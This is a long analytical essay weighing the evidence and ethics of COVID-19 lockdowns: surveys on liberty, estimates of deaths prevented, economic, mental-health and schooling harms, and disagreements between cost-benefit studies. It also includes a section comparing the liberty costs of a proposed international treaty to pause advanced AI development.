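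In *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg (2020) argued that leaders failed in a duty to their citizens in the spring of 2020 by imposing lockdowns based on data and models too poor to support such severe restrictions. They accepted that a government could in theory justify a lockdown, and they did not argue that milder policies would have been better. They treated freedom as the default and held that greater impositions need stronger justification. They compared lockdown to holding a suspect for a long time without enough evidence to convict.

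Van Basshuysen and White (2021), in *Were Lockdowns Justified?*, disputed the facts behind this argument but left open whether the lockdowns were justified. One dispute is over a model from Imperial College London that put American deaths at about two million. Critics called this a wildly exaggerated prediction. White and colleagues answer that it was a projection of what would happen if nobody took any precautions, which the modellers themselves called unlikely. Both sides have a point, since such a figure is useful only as an upper limit.

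The main reply to Brennan and colleagues is that waiting for evidence can also cause deaths. White and colleagues think a government may act on weaker evidence when ordinary conduct exposes others to unacceptable risk and waiting would make the harm impossible to prevent. By mid-March 2020, researchers had estimated that COVID-19 killed about 0.66% of those infected, and British advisers thought their country was two to four weeks behind Italy, where hospitals were close to collapse. If infections double every four days, they grow about elevenfold during a two-week wait for better data.

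This reply is convincing for the first weeks of an epidemic, and White and colleagues claim little more than that. They limit it to rich countries that could soften the harm of a lockdown, and they compare the first order to holding a suspect for 24 hours before bringing charges. After three months, a government has had time to gather evidence, so Brennan and colleagues' demand is convincing again. A law could accommodate both arguments by letting the government act at once but ending the order after a few weeks unless ministers published new evidence for it.

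In their later exchange with van Basshuysen and White, Brennan and colleagues stressed that failing in this duty is different from choosing the wrong policy. A minister who orders a lockdown on a guess may turn out to be right, but has still taken a large risk with other people's freedom.

### What people said they would give up

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys designed to measure how people trade liberty for health. One collected about 535,000 responses in 13 countries between March 2020 and January 2021, from roughly 1,000 people per country each week. Another asked 13,352 people in seven countries more detailed questions in the spring of 2020. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms for the health and well-being of society in a crisis like the pandemic. The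 researchers counted anyone who answered 6 or more as willing.

At the start of the pandemic, an average of 77% of respondents were willing to give up some liberty, ranging from 42% in Japan to 83% in China. The US average was about 61%, which does not show how much less willing some groups were. People in the poorest quarter by income were 14 percentage points less willing than those in the richest quarter. Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans, although COVID-19 hit Black communities harder. Alsan and colleagues suggest this is because Black Americans, after a long struggle for equal rights, have few other routes to political power.

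The detailed survey came closer to testing which trade-offs participants would accept. For each measure, they gave the minimum number of lives it would have to save, out of every 100 people who would otherwise die of COVID-19, for them to support it.

| Measure | Average number of lives |
|---|---|
| Close the border to foreigners | 43 |
| Recommend that people stay at home | 43 |
| Track the phones of people who test positive | 49 |
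| Arrest people who go out without permission | 52 |
| Track everyone's phones | 55 |

It is hard to tell from these answers how many deaths people would accept to keep their liberty. A recommendation leaves everybody legally free to go out, yet people wanted it to save 43 lives in 100, only nine fewer than the 52 they required of a policy of arrests. Many probably chose a number near the middle of the scale. The question also left out how many people would otherwise die, so 52 in 100 could mean 520 lives or 52,000. A choice experiment could instead ask people to choose between, for example, six weeks of confinement with 10,000 deaths and ten weeks with 7,000. From many such choices, an analyst could estimate how many deaths people would accept to avoid a week of confinement.

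Worry about health also changes how people answer. Alsan and colleagues showed a random half of the participants outside China how quickly the virus could spread and overwhelm hospitals. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in worry about health made people 16 points more likely to be willing to sacrifice their own rights. It also lowered by about 14 the number of lives that tracking everyone would have to save for people to accept it. A separate estimate, based on weekly changes in local death rates, put the effect on willingness to sacrifice rights at 10.5 points. The experiment found no clear effect on support for restricting movement, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

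As people became less worried between March and mid-June 2020, they also became less willing to give up rights. A government that used answers people gave in April to justify an order in June would be relying on consent that some people had withdrawn.

The answers can be taken seriously because they correlated with real choices about donations and petitions. They show that most people are willing to trade off civil liberties, which supports weighing those liberties against other outcomes. But they are not evidence against a side constraint, which is meant to protect the people who refuse to give up their rights. In the detailed survey, about 72% of the comparison group would sacrifice their own rights, and 71% would impose strict limits on other people's. Only the willingness to sacrifice one's own rights resembles consent.

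### Whose freedom an AI pause would limit

Enforcing a pause on advanced AI could require extensive controls, even though it would not confine anyone to their home. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades.

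| Group | What the treaty would restrict | How the coalition would check |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and unapproved training above 10²² | US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Researchers | Work on making general AI more capable | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence |
| Chip owners | Keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth) outside monitored sites | Registers, inspections and notice of transfers |
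| Users | Access to more capable general systems than today's | Through the limits on developers |

Someone who counts lost liberty as a cost will find these restrictions small compared with a lockdown. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Chip owners mostly lose money, which governments can repay. The draft suggests that the United States could use its power to take private property for public use, with compensation. There are far more users, but they mainly lose future benefits.

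The limits on research will trouble people who value free inquiry for its own sake. Scher and colleagues agree that such limits are normally a bad idea, but think milder measures would fail. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run too small to need approval could match one that the treaty now bans in a little over four years. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller computers, perhaps including those in people's homes. If the trend continues, this is a strong argument that limits on chips alone would not be enough. But it does not show that the research limits would work, since an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre.

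Exposing people to a risk they did not accept also infringes their liberty, which is a reply to developers who object that they are only running their own code on their own machines. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. White and colleagues retell a supporting example from Jason Brennan, one of the critics of the lockdown evidence. Some astronauts drink untreated water on an unexplored planet, come home and refuse quarantine. Brennan thinks the state may confine them by force, although nobody knows whether they are infected. AI developers are more like these astronauts than like ordinary people in an epidemic, because they are few and easy to identify, and they chose to create the risk.

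Unlike the astronauts' neighbours, the public might gain a great deal from the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people now alive would live longer on average if superintelligence arrived reasonably soon, even at a high risk of catastrophe, and compares building it to risky surgery. If he is right, the risk might work to people's advantage and so meet part of Hansson's condition. But a surgeon normally needs consent even for an operation that would help the patient. A dying person who would gladly take the risk can also object that a pause denies them the operation. Nobody can get everyone's consent either to build superintelligence or to pause, so a fair decision would have to come from public institutions and not from the developers alone.

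A pause also needs evidence. The 10% figure rests on expert opinion, without observed evidence comparable to that from Italy's hospitals. In an emergency, expert opinion could justify a short halt, but decades of restrictions would need a fresh case.

Bostrom also warns that enforcing a pause could create a strong control apparatus and make the world more totalitarian, and that a brief moratorium could become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely these dangers are. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That would require a superintelligence that obeyed them, which the draft treats as unlikely without a long delay. Their proposed safeguards, such as joint control by several countries, narrow powers and transparency, are a better answer to Bostrom.

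His worry about permanence is harder to dismiss because the draft's voting rules would give the United States and China each a veto over changes to the training limits, so either could block a relaxation the other wanted. Limits that expired unless both governments renewed them would remove that problem, but either government could then end the pause by refusing to renew.

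## What pandemic restrictions did to deaths, livelihoods and mental health

Many people in Europe were already staying at home by the time most governments ordered them to in March 2020, so it is hard to tell how much difference the orders made. Published estimates of the deaths that restrictions prevented in Europe that spring range from about 6,000 to more than three million. The same difficulty affects estimates of lost jobs, depression and missed schooling, though people had much less choice about some of these than others.

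### From 6,000 deaths to 3.1 million

The highest figure comes from Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They used the deaths reported in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020 to estimate how many people had been infected a few weeks earlier. From these infections they estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. It fell from about 3.8 to an average of 0.66, and an epidemic shrinks when the number is below 1. When they ran the model again with the number held at its starting value, it produced 3.1 million more deaths, with a range of 2.8 to 3.5 million.

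In this model, the reproduction number could change only on the dates when governments introduced a measure. If frightened people began avoiding one another a week before a lockdown, the model would still attribute the change to some measure. The statistician Simon Wood explains in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020) that this would tend to be lockdown, because the model favoured a few large changes over several small ones and assumed that the earlier measures worked equally well in every country, while the effect of lockdown could vary. His analysis of British deaths suggested that infections were falling before the full lockdown. In Sweden, which had no lockdown, they began to fall only a day or two later than in Britain.

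Flaxman and colleagues called the simulation without measures "illustrative only". They conceded that people would have changed their behaviour anyway, so the simulation overestimates deaths. It also leaves out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused, which lowers the estimate.

Other assumptions matter as much. Joffe and Redman cite a re-estimate that allowed for differences in how easily people catch the virus or how many others they meet, which cut the figure of 3.1 million to about 132,000. Another let the reproduction number change gradually and found that it had already fallen to 1.11 in Britain when lockdown began. Joffe and Redman were collecting studies that found little benefit from lockdowns, so their sample is not balanced. But the re-estimates show that similar death counts are compatible with very different effects of lockdown.

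The lowest figure comes from *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, a meta-analysis by Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024). They screened 19,646 studies and used 22, leaving out epidemic models and keeping only studies that compared changes in mortality between places with different rules. Eight of the 22 used an Oxford University index of how strict each government's rules were. The average European lockdown scored 76 on the index, and recommendations alone would have scored 44. Herby and colleagues calculated that the extra strictness cut COVID-19 deaths by 3.2%, or about 6,000 deaths in Europe and 4,000 in the United States by the end of June 2020.

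The two figures differ mostly because they use different counterfactuals. Each row for this hypothetical country adds something to the row above it.

| Response to the epidemic | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Nobody changes their behaviour | 100,000 |
| People take care of their own accord | 40,000 |
| The government also gives advice | 31,000 |
| The government also orders people to stay at home | 30,000 |

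The response prevented 70,000 deaths, which is the difference between the top row and the last. The order accounts for 1,000 of those, or 3.2% of the deaths in the row for advice. Both figures are correct, but only the 1,000 measures what a government gains by making caution compulsory.

The real 3.2% estimate is less certain than the one in the invented example. Herby and colleagues gave more weight to studies with smaller margins of error, so three of the eight, which found reductions of 4.0%, 2.4% and 0.3%, carry about three-quarters of the weight. But the eight results range from a 12% increase in deaths to a 35% decrease. They differ by much more than their stated margins can explain, so the margins miss the main sources of error. The unweighted average of the eight is an 8.9% reduction. *Did lockdowns work?* (2023), the Institute of Economic Affairs' book version of the meta-analysis,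 also combines studies of particular measures, such as business closures and mask mandates, into an estimated reduction of 10.7%, or 23,000 deaths in Europe.

Critics of the first draft complained in 2022 that it defined lockdown oddly, as any single compulsory measure, and excluded modelling studies, according to the fact-checking site Science Feedback. Neither complaint much weakens the 3.2% estimate. The estimate uses an index of how strict the rules were, so it does not depend on how lockdown is defined. A model that assumes people would not have changed their behaviour without the rules cannot show whether they would have.

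Reverse causation is a bigger problem. If governments impose stricter rules where an outbreak is worse, strict places will have more deaths even when the rules work. Herby and colleagues reply that governments mostly copied their neighbours, and that none of 37 European countries had recorded more than one death per million people when its rules became strict. But deaths follow infections by two or three weeks, so low death counts at that point are weak evidence that the outbreaks were equally advanced.

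Herby and colleagues also concede that lockdowns may have worked partly as a signal. They cite a survey that was under way when Boris Johnson announced the British lockdown. People who answered just after the announcement were more worried than those who answered just before it, and more likely to say they had stopped going out at all. Such signals also reach people in other countries. If Italy's lockdown frightened people in Stockholm into staying at home, a comparison between Italy and Sweden would miss that benefit.

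Five studies built a "synthetic" Sweden, a weighted mix of countries that resembled it before they locked down, and compared its later deaths with Sweden's. Born, Dietrich and Müller estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have cut Swedish deaths by about 38%. Another of the studies estimated that about 3,400 deaths were avoidable, but the result was not statistically significant.

Herby (2026), in *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy*, objects that four of the five studies matched countries on less than four weeks of data. He also tested the method by splitting Sweden's regions into four groups by the week of their winter school holiday, because families who went skiing in the Alps in late February brought the virus home. None of the groups locked down, yet the method found a notable benefit from lockdown only for the regions with the late-February holiday.

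This is a good warning about short data series, but it is less decisive than Herby suggests. A lockdown interrupts infections that are multiplying, so it should save the most lives where the virus has already spread furthest. It is harder to explain why the estimated benefit turned negative in the other three groups by the end of the summer. Uneven early spread is also a problem for the studies in Herby's own meta-analysis, because an early lead in infections grows over time and comparing trends does not remove it.

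### One week earlier in England

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in November 2025 that Britain should have locked down a week before 23 March 2020. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* estimates that the delay led to about 23,000 more deaths in England by 1 July. The Inquiry rejected the criticism that the UK's four governments were wrong to lock down at all, but blamed them for acting so late that they had no other choice.

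Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) used a model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* to estimate that locking down a week earlier could have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, a difference of 23,000. The lower number could be anywhere from 15,900 to 38,400, which puts the reduction between about 10,000 and 33,000. They estimated that locking down a week later would have raised deaths to 132,800. Timing mattered this much because infections were multiplying. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used another model and found that acting a week earlier would have led to 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and shortened the full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

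The meta-analysis found that strict lockdown rules cut deaths by only about 3% compared with advice, while the Inquiry's figure comes from a model in which the whole British response, advice included, starts a week earlier. An article in UnHerd (2025) called the Inquiry's figure "simply not credible" because of the 3% finding, but the two estimates measure different things.

The Inquiry's executive summary obscured this by stating that modelling had "established" how many deaths a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March would have prevented. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticised that word as too certain. Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College modeller whose evidence the Inquiry used, had confirmed to the regulator that the model brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures that the government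 had announced on 16 March. The Inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), accepted in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that "established" was too definitive, but stood by the finding, which he said rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

The correction weakens the case for making restrictions mandatory more than the case for acting early. If advice had come on 9 March, it would have saved some of the 23,000, and the Inquiry thinks that earlier restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The model also assumes that people would have responded as strongly a week earlier, when far fewer had died and the news from hospitals was less alarming. Its count stops in July, and Knock and colleagues note that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also moved its autumn measures forward.

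### Empty shops with and without an order

The Inquiry's first report, as quoted by UnHerd (2024), stated that lockdown "in part accounted for" a 25% fall in British output between February and April 2020. To estimate lockdown's share of the fall, an analyst needs to compare places where people feared the virus equally but lived under different rules.

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile-phone records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses to study the effect of stay-at-home orders. They compared similar businesses on opposite sides of state and county borders where only one side had an order. The businesses were in the same commuting zone, an area in which people live and work, so customers on both sides watched the same local news and faced much the same outbreak. Total visits fell by about 60 percentage points,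 and the orders accounted for only 7 of those points. Visits began to fall before the orders, fell further where a county reported more deaths, and shifted from crowded shops to quieter ones. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered just as modestly.

*Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues, 2020) compared bank transactions in Denmark, which closed much of its economy, and Sweden, which closed much less. Spending fell by about 29% in Denmark and 25% in Sweden, which suggests that the closures caused only a small part of the drop. People most at risk from the virus cut their spending less in Denmark than in Sweden, perhaps because the closures made them feel safer.

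Restrictions may have affected jobs more than shopping. In *Effects of Social Distancing Policy on Labor Market Outcomes*, Gupta, Montenovo and colleagues (2020) compared American states that imposed restrictions at different times and attributed about 60% of the fall in employment between January and April to state policies. The two American results can both be true, because an order can force a restaurant to lay off its waiters even if most of its customers have already gone. But states that acted early may also have had more frightened residents, and comparing neighbours across a border controls better for fear.

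Border comparisons probably understate the effect of the orders in one respect, because an order in Illinois may also alarm people across the river in Iowa. Even so, they suggest the orders caused a minority of the lost trade. Herby and colleagues credit voluntary caution with much of the fall in deaths, yet they weigh the small benefit they find from lockdowns against "the enormous economic costs associated with lockdowns". Those costs should likewise be divided between lockdowns and voluntary caution.

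The harm closures did to workers also depended on government support. American unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to nearly 15% in April. In Britain, where the state paid most of the wages of employees whose work had stopped, unemployment peaked at just over 5%.

### Depression, anxiety and suicide

The most widely cited estimate of the psychological harm comes from the Global Burden of Disease project, which compiles statistics on illness worldwide. *Global prevalence and burden of depressive and anxiety disorders* (2021), a paper from the project, estimated that 2020 saw 53 million extra cases of major depression, a 28% increase, and 76 million extra cases of anxiety disorders, a 26% increase. Women and young people had the largest increases.

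The researchers had usable survey data from only a few dozen studies, mostly in rich countries. They estimated the rest with a statistical model based on infection rates and on how much less people moved around. People moved around less both because they were ordered to and because they were afraid. They might also have become depressed because of bereavement, illness, isolation or losing a job. Like excess deaths, the 53 million figure therefore combines the effects of the pandemic and the response to it, so it does not measure the harm done by lockdowns alone.

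In May 2020, England let people leave home more freely about two weeks before Scotland did, creating a natural experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of the rules. *Impact of COVID-19 lockdowns on mental health* (Serrano-Alarcón, Kentikelenis and colleagues, 2022) used a survey that followed the same households over time in both countries. Mental health improved more in England after the change, mainly among people with less education or money. This is good evidence that confinement itself did harm, but the study covers the easing of a lockdown after two months, so it can't show how much of the distress in March came from the order to stay home.

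For adults on average, much of the early distress seems to have faded or to have been small. *Comparison of mental health symptoms before and during the covid-19 pandemic* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from 134 groups of people surveyed both before and during the pandemic. General mental health and anxiety had hardly changed, and depression had worsened only slightly. These studies again came mostly from rich countries, and an average can hide a minority who became seriously ill.

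Other surveys found longer-lasting declines in mental health. According to the Office for National Statistics, 10% of British adults had moderate or severe depressive symptoms just before the pandemic, 21% in early 2021 and 16% in autumn 2022. By then, legal restrictions had been over for months and energy bills were rising steeply. NHS surveys found that about one in eight English children aged 8 to 16 had a probable mental disorder in 2017, and about one in five in 2023. Lost schooling and isolation may explain some of that rise, but some of it may have happened in the almost three years between the first survey and the virus's arrival.

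Suicides did not surge in the first months of the pandemic, although many people had feared they would. *Suicide trends in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Pirkis, John and colleagues, 2021) compared suicides up to July 2020 with earlier trends in 21 countries and found no clear increase in any of them, and decreases in some. *Increase in suicide following an initial decline during the COVID-19 pandemic in Japan* (Tanaka and Okamoto, 2021) reported that monthly suicides in Japan fell by 14% from February to June 2020, then rose by 16% from July to October. The later rise was 37% among women and 49% among children and adolescents. Japan's emergency declaration had ended in May and had carried no penalties for going out, so a legal lockdown cannot be the direct cause of the rise. Neither study separates the effects of policy from those of the pandemic, because both compare each country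 only with its own past.

### Closed schools

Legal orders matter more for lost schooling than for the other harms, and voluntary caution explains much less of it. A worried customer can avoid a restaurant that is open, but a family that wants its child in class cannot send them to a closed school.

Dutch pupils sat national tests just before and just after an eight-week school closure in 2020. Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021), in *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared the progress of about 350,000 primary pupils with progress in the previous three years. The average pupil lost about 3 percentile points, or a fifth of a school year, which is roughly the length of the closure. Pupils typically learned little or nothing at home, despite the country's excellent broadband. Losses were up to 60% larger among children of less-educated parents.

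A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the pandemic itself held the children back, through illness or worry at home. Sweden kept its primary schools open, and *No learning loss in Sweden during the pandemic* (Hallin, Danielsson and colleagues, 2022) found that young pupils there read as well as earlier year groups had. *Pandemic Schooling Mode and Student Test Scores* (Jack, Halloran and colleagues, 2023) compared neighbouring American school districts. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of pupils who passed state mathematics tests fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points. The fall was 13.4 points smaller in districts that taught fully in person than in fully remote ones. The comparison isn't perfect, because districts chose how to teach, but together with the Swedish result it is strong evidence that closures caused most of the early loss.

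The learning loss persisted into 2024. In that year's National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main American test of school standards, 13- and 14-year-olds scored 8 points lower in mathematics than the same age group in 2019, with no improvement since 2022. Reading scores fell by another 2 points between 2022 and 2024, when schools were open. Closures can't easily explain that later decline unless they did lasting damage to attendance and habits. Researchers who measure the harm later have to rule out more other causes.

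The Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that lockdown left "lasting scars", especially on children, and that quicker action could have shortened the lockdown, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

### Harms that arrive late

Ministers in 2020 saw the death toll every evening, but they had no similar measure of lost learning. The Dutch results took months to appear, and the effect on those pupils' earnings will not be clear until the 2030s or later. Suicides are also counted late in England, because a coroner must investigate each suspected case before the death can be registered, which often takes more than six months.

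Deaths from delayed medical care take even longer to appear. Maringe, Spicer and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on cancer deaths*, predicted that late diagnosis would cause about 3,300 to 3,600 extra deaths in England from four common cancers within five years. The Inquiry acknowledges that the "Stay At Home" campaign risked discouraging people who needed treatment. But patients also stayed away because they feared infection, and hospitals full of COVID-19 patients would have postponed appointments even without a lockdown.

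This delay can lead governments to neglect secondary harms, but it also makes those harms easier to exaggerate. Yanovskiy and Socol (2022), in *Are Lockdowns Effective in Managing Pandemics?*, estimated that lockdowns may cause 20 times more life years to be lost than saved. They converted an estimated $30 billion cost of Israel's lockdowns into lost years of life at a fixed price per year, rather than counting deaths. The result therefore depends on that price and on attributing the whole $30 billion to the lockdowns.

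Better data could settle much of this in the next epidemic. Weekly tests of a random sample of the population, starting before any lockdown order, would show when infections began to fall, without having to infer it from deaths weeks later. Britain's infection survey began in late April 2020, a month after the first lockdown started. Phone records and regular surveys of how many people each person meets could show whether contacts fell after news of the epidemic, official advice or the lockdown order.

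Governments could also draw lots to decide which of several similar districts reopen first. In spring 2020, the TRAiN trial in Oslo similarly chose about half of 3,764 gym members at random and gave them access to reopened gyms. It found only one infection, too few to show what would happen when the virus is common, but the method would work for schools and shops. Researchers could measure harms that take longer to appear by linking each pupil's weeks of school closure to later exam results, medical records and earnings.

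Even a perfect local trial could not measure the effect of the alarm that one country's lockdown spreads to others, because every district in the trial would be exposed to it. No country in 2020 experienced the virus without that alarm.

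## Why cost-benefit studies of the same restrictions disagree

Economists began comparing the costs and benefits of pandemic restrictions within weeks of the first lockdowns. Their estimates range from a net gain of more than $5 trillion in the United States to worldwide costs at least five times the benefits. The studies differ on facts, such as how many people would have died without restrictions, and on the value of a year of life. Putting one study's inputs into another shows how much each kind of difference changes the result.

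### Two favourable American studies

Greenstone and Nigam (2020), in *Does Social Distancing Matter?*, used an Imperial College model to project that three to four months of moderate distancing would save 1.7 million American lives by October 2020. About 630,000 of these people would otherwise have died because intensive care units were full. Using a value of a statistical life that varies with age, they valued the benefit at about $8 trillion, or $60,000 per household, and found that roughly 90% of it would go to people aged 50 or older. They did not estimate what distancing would cost.

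*The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve* (Thunström, Newbold and colleagues, 2020) estimates that distancing produces a net gain of $5.16 trillion. In its model, distancing cuts contacts between people by 38%, which lowers total infections from 287 million to 188 million. It also keeps the number of people infected at once below 36 million, the most that hospitals can cope with. The death rate is 0.5% for infections within that limit and 1.5% for those above it. Distancing saves 1.24 million lives, worth $12.4 trillion at $10 million each. It costs $7.21 trillion in lost output over 30 years, because output falls by 6.2% in 2020 with distancing and by 2% without it.

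That gain would disappear if hospitals could cope with 54.6 million infected people at once. A British model, *Reducing the basic reproduction number of COVID-19*, is just as sensitive to hospital capacity. In that model, a lockdown ending at any time between November 2020 and October 2021 is worth its cost if capacity is limited, but no length of lockdown is worth its cost if capacity is unlimited.

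The 2% figure is probably too low. American shops lost most of their customers with or without an order, so even without distancing rules, output would have fallen by more than 2% and fewer people would have died than estimated. Correcting for this would reduce both the estimated benefits and the estimated costs of the rules, and it is hard to tell which would shrink more.

The value placed on each death prevented matters at least as much. Thunström and colleagues calculate that distancing is worthwhile only if that value averages more than $5.85 million, and that Greenstone and Nigam's age-adjusted values average $4.51 million. At that average, the 1.24 million lives saved are worth $5.6 trillion, which is less than distancing costs. A re-analysis quoted in *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* (2020) found that using the same value per statistical life for every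 age would more than double Greenstone and Nigam's estimate of the benefits. For another policy, using a constant value per life year turned a net gain into a loss.

### The same deaths at a lower price

Joffe (2021), in *COVID-19*, reached one of the most unfavourable verdicts on lockdowns. A Canadian intensive-care doctor who had at first supported them, he reworked figures that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers had published on the American epidemic. Cutler and Summers put lost output at $7.6 trillion and the losses from death, lasting illness and poor mental health at $8.6 trillion. If lockdown causes the first loss and prevents the second, its benefits slightly exceed its costs.

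Joffe kept Cutler and Summers's figures for lost output and deaths (625,000), but counted each death as the loss of five healthy years worth $100,000 each, or $500,000 in total, instead of $7 million. That change alone cuts the benefits to about $4.5 trillion, which makes them smaller than the costs. Joffe also reduced the value of avoiding lasting illness and attributed half of the mental harm to lockdown, which brought the costs to 5.2 times the benefits.

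Joffe's calculation for the whole world uses WELLBYs. If half of humanity caught the virus and 0.3% of those infected died, there would be 11.7 million deaths. At five healthy years per death and 6 WELLBYs per year, preventing them is worth about 360 million WELLBYs. The costs are 333 million WELLBYs for loneliness, 280 million for unemployment and 1.2 billion for the recession, or about five times the benefits. Joffe attributes the whole recession to lockdowns, which the evidence on voluntary caution contradicts. If lockdowns caused only half of the recession and half of the unemployment, the costs would still be about three times the benefits.

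Miles, Stedman and Heald (2020) argued in *Living with COVID-19* that lockdown is a health policy, and that British officials should judge it by the standards they apply to cancer or diabetes treatment. Their simplest calculation, given in VoxEU's *UK lockdown balancing costs against benefits*, uses assumptions generous to lockdown. They assumed that three months of lockdown would save 440,000 people, who would each gain ten healthy years. At £30,000 a year, the upper end of NICE's range at the time, the benefit is £132 billion. They attributed two-thirds of the expected fall in 2020 output to lockdown, which gives a cost of about £200 billion.

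This result depends on the choice of £30,000. That figure suits a fixed health budget, but most of the £200 billion would never have gone to hospitals. At HM Treasury's £70,000, the benefit is £308 billion, which exceeds the cost. Miles and colleagues maintain that costs would probably exceed benefits even at three times NICE's figure. In this generous case the benefit would then be £396 billion, so their claim depends on their other cases, in which lockdown saves fewer lives. Relying on those cases is reasonable, because the 440,000 figure assumes that nobody would have taken precautions without an order, which they themselves call "wildly unlikely".

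### Where the counting stops

Miles and colleagues also considered keeping the lockdown for another 13 weeks from mid-June 2020. Kent (2020), in *Counting the costs of COVID-19*, objected that they counted nothing after the thirteenth week. By mid-September, Britain would have 13 deaths a week and falling under continued lockdown, compared with 7,572 a week and rising in the worst case for easing. Stopping the count there treats these two situations as equally good.

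Miles and colleagues replied that a country with few past infections has more people left to infect, so it might fare worse once it reopened. Kent accepts this if there is no prospect of a vaccine or better treatment. But by June 2020 doctors knew that the steroid dexamethasone saved some severely ill patients, and any chance of further progress gave delay some value. Delay turned out to be very valuable, because Britain began vaccinating that December.

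Kent also showed that the result can depend on how often a government repeats the calculation. Suppose an invented country has 1,000 deaths a week, and deaths rise by 15% a week without a lockdown and fall by 30% a week with one. Each week of lockdown does as much harm as 800 deaths. A government that looks one week ahead declines to lock down, because doing so would prevent only 450 deaths the next week. It declines again in each of the next three weeks, when the figures are about 518, 595 and 684. But a four-week lockdown from the start would have prevented about 3,970 deaths and done as much harm as 3,200. Each weekly calculation leaves out the deaths that this week's infections cause later.

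In April 2020, Layard and colleagues compared ending the UK lockdown on the first of each month with ending it a month later, and recommended ending it in mid-June. The table gives their estimates in thousands of WELLBYs, with some items combined. Its last row leaves out the fear that unemployment causes among people who still have jobs.

| Effect of ending on the 1st, not a month later | May | June | July | August |
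|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher incomes | 480 | 660 | 860 | 1,030 |
| Less unemployment | 790 | 820 | 840 | 860 |
| Mental health, trust in government, schooling | 340 | 410 | 510 | 620 |
| More COVID-19 deaths | −1,580 | −1,580 | −1,580 | −1,580 |
| More road deaths, commuting and pollution | −300 | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| Net benefit | −270 | 10 | 330 | 630 |
| Net benefit without others' fear | −860 | −605 | −300 | −15 |

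The deaths row is calculated on the assumption that each extra month of lockdown saves 35,000 people, who would have lived another six years at 7.5 WELLBYs a year. Income has much less weight than in most studies. A 1% rise in one person's income for a year adds only 0.002 WELLBYs, so one year of life counts as much as that rise for 3,750 people. VoxEU puts the implied price of a life year at £750,000, 25 times the NICE figure.

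Even at that value, lockdown stops being worthwhile in June, largely because of unemployment. Layard and colleagues count a year without work as a loss of 0.7 WELLBYs for the unemployed person and another 2.1 for the worry it causes everyone else. Someone who refuses to add up small anxieties against deaths would omit the 2.1 and keep the lockdown through August. Layard and colleagues also expected unemployment to reach 10% by May, about twice its eventual peak. They call their numbers "purely illustrative", and the June result, a net gain of 10,000 WELLBYs against 1.58 million lost to deaths, is too close to zero to support a particular end date.

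### Turning lost income into deaths

Some researchers avoid putting a price on life by estimating how many deaths the economic damage would cause. *Lives saved and lost in the first six month of the US* (Yakusheva, van den Broek-Altenburg and colleagues, 2022) compares all American measures from March to August 2020 with doing nothing.

The study assumed that without any measures 60% to 70% of the population would have caught the virus and 0.53% to 0.82% of those infected would have died. Subtracting the 183,050 people who did die by the end of August leaves between 866,350 and 1,711,150 lives saved. To estimate deaths caused by the economic loss, the study divided a $2.23 trillion loss of output by the loss that causes one death, which seven earlier studies put at between $9.1 million and $38.5 million. That figure is lower when the loss falls on everyone in proportion to income and higher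 when richer people, who can better afford it, bear more.

| | Saved by the measures | Lost to the downturn | Saved for each one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 866,350 to 1,711,150 | 57,922 to 245,055 | 3.5 to 30 |
| Quality-adjusted life years | 4.9 to 9.7 million | 2.1 to 8.9 million | 0.55 to 4.6 |

Under every assumption, the measures saved more lives than the downturn took. But they may have lost more quality-adjusted life years than they saved, because the ranges for the two overlap. The ranges overlap because Yakusheva and colleagues assign 5.64 of these years to each person saved from COVID-19 and 36.1 to each person killed by the downturn.

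The estimate of 36.1 healthy years lost per death looks too high. That is how many an American of median age, about 38, could expect to have left. But people near 38 seldom die, and some of the studies behind the $9.1 million to $38.5 million range followed men in their late forties and fifties. If each death from the downturn took fewer than about 20 healthy years, the measures would have a net benefit even under the most pessimistic combination of the other figures.

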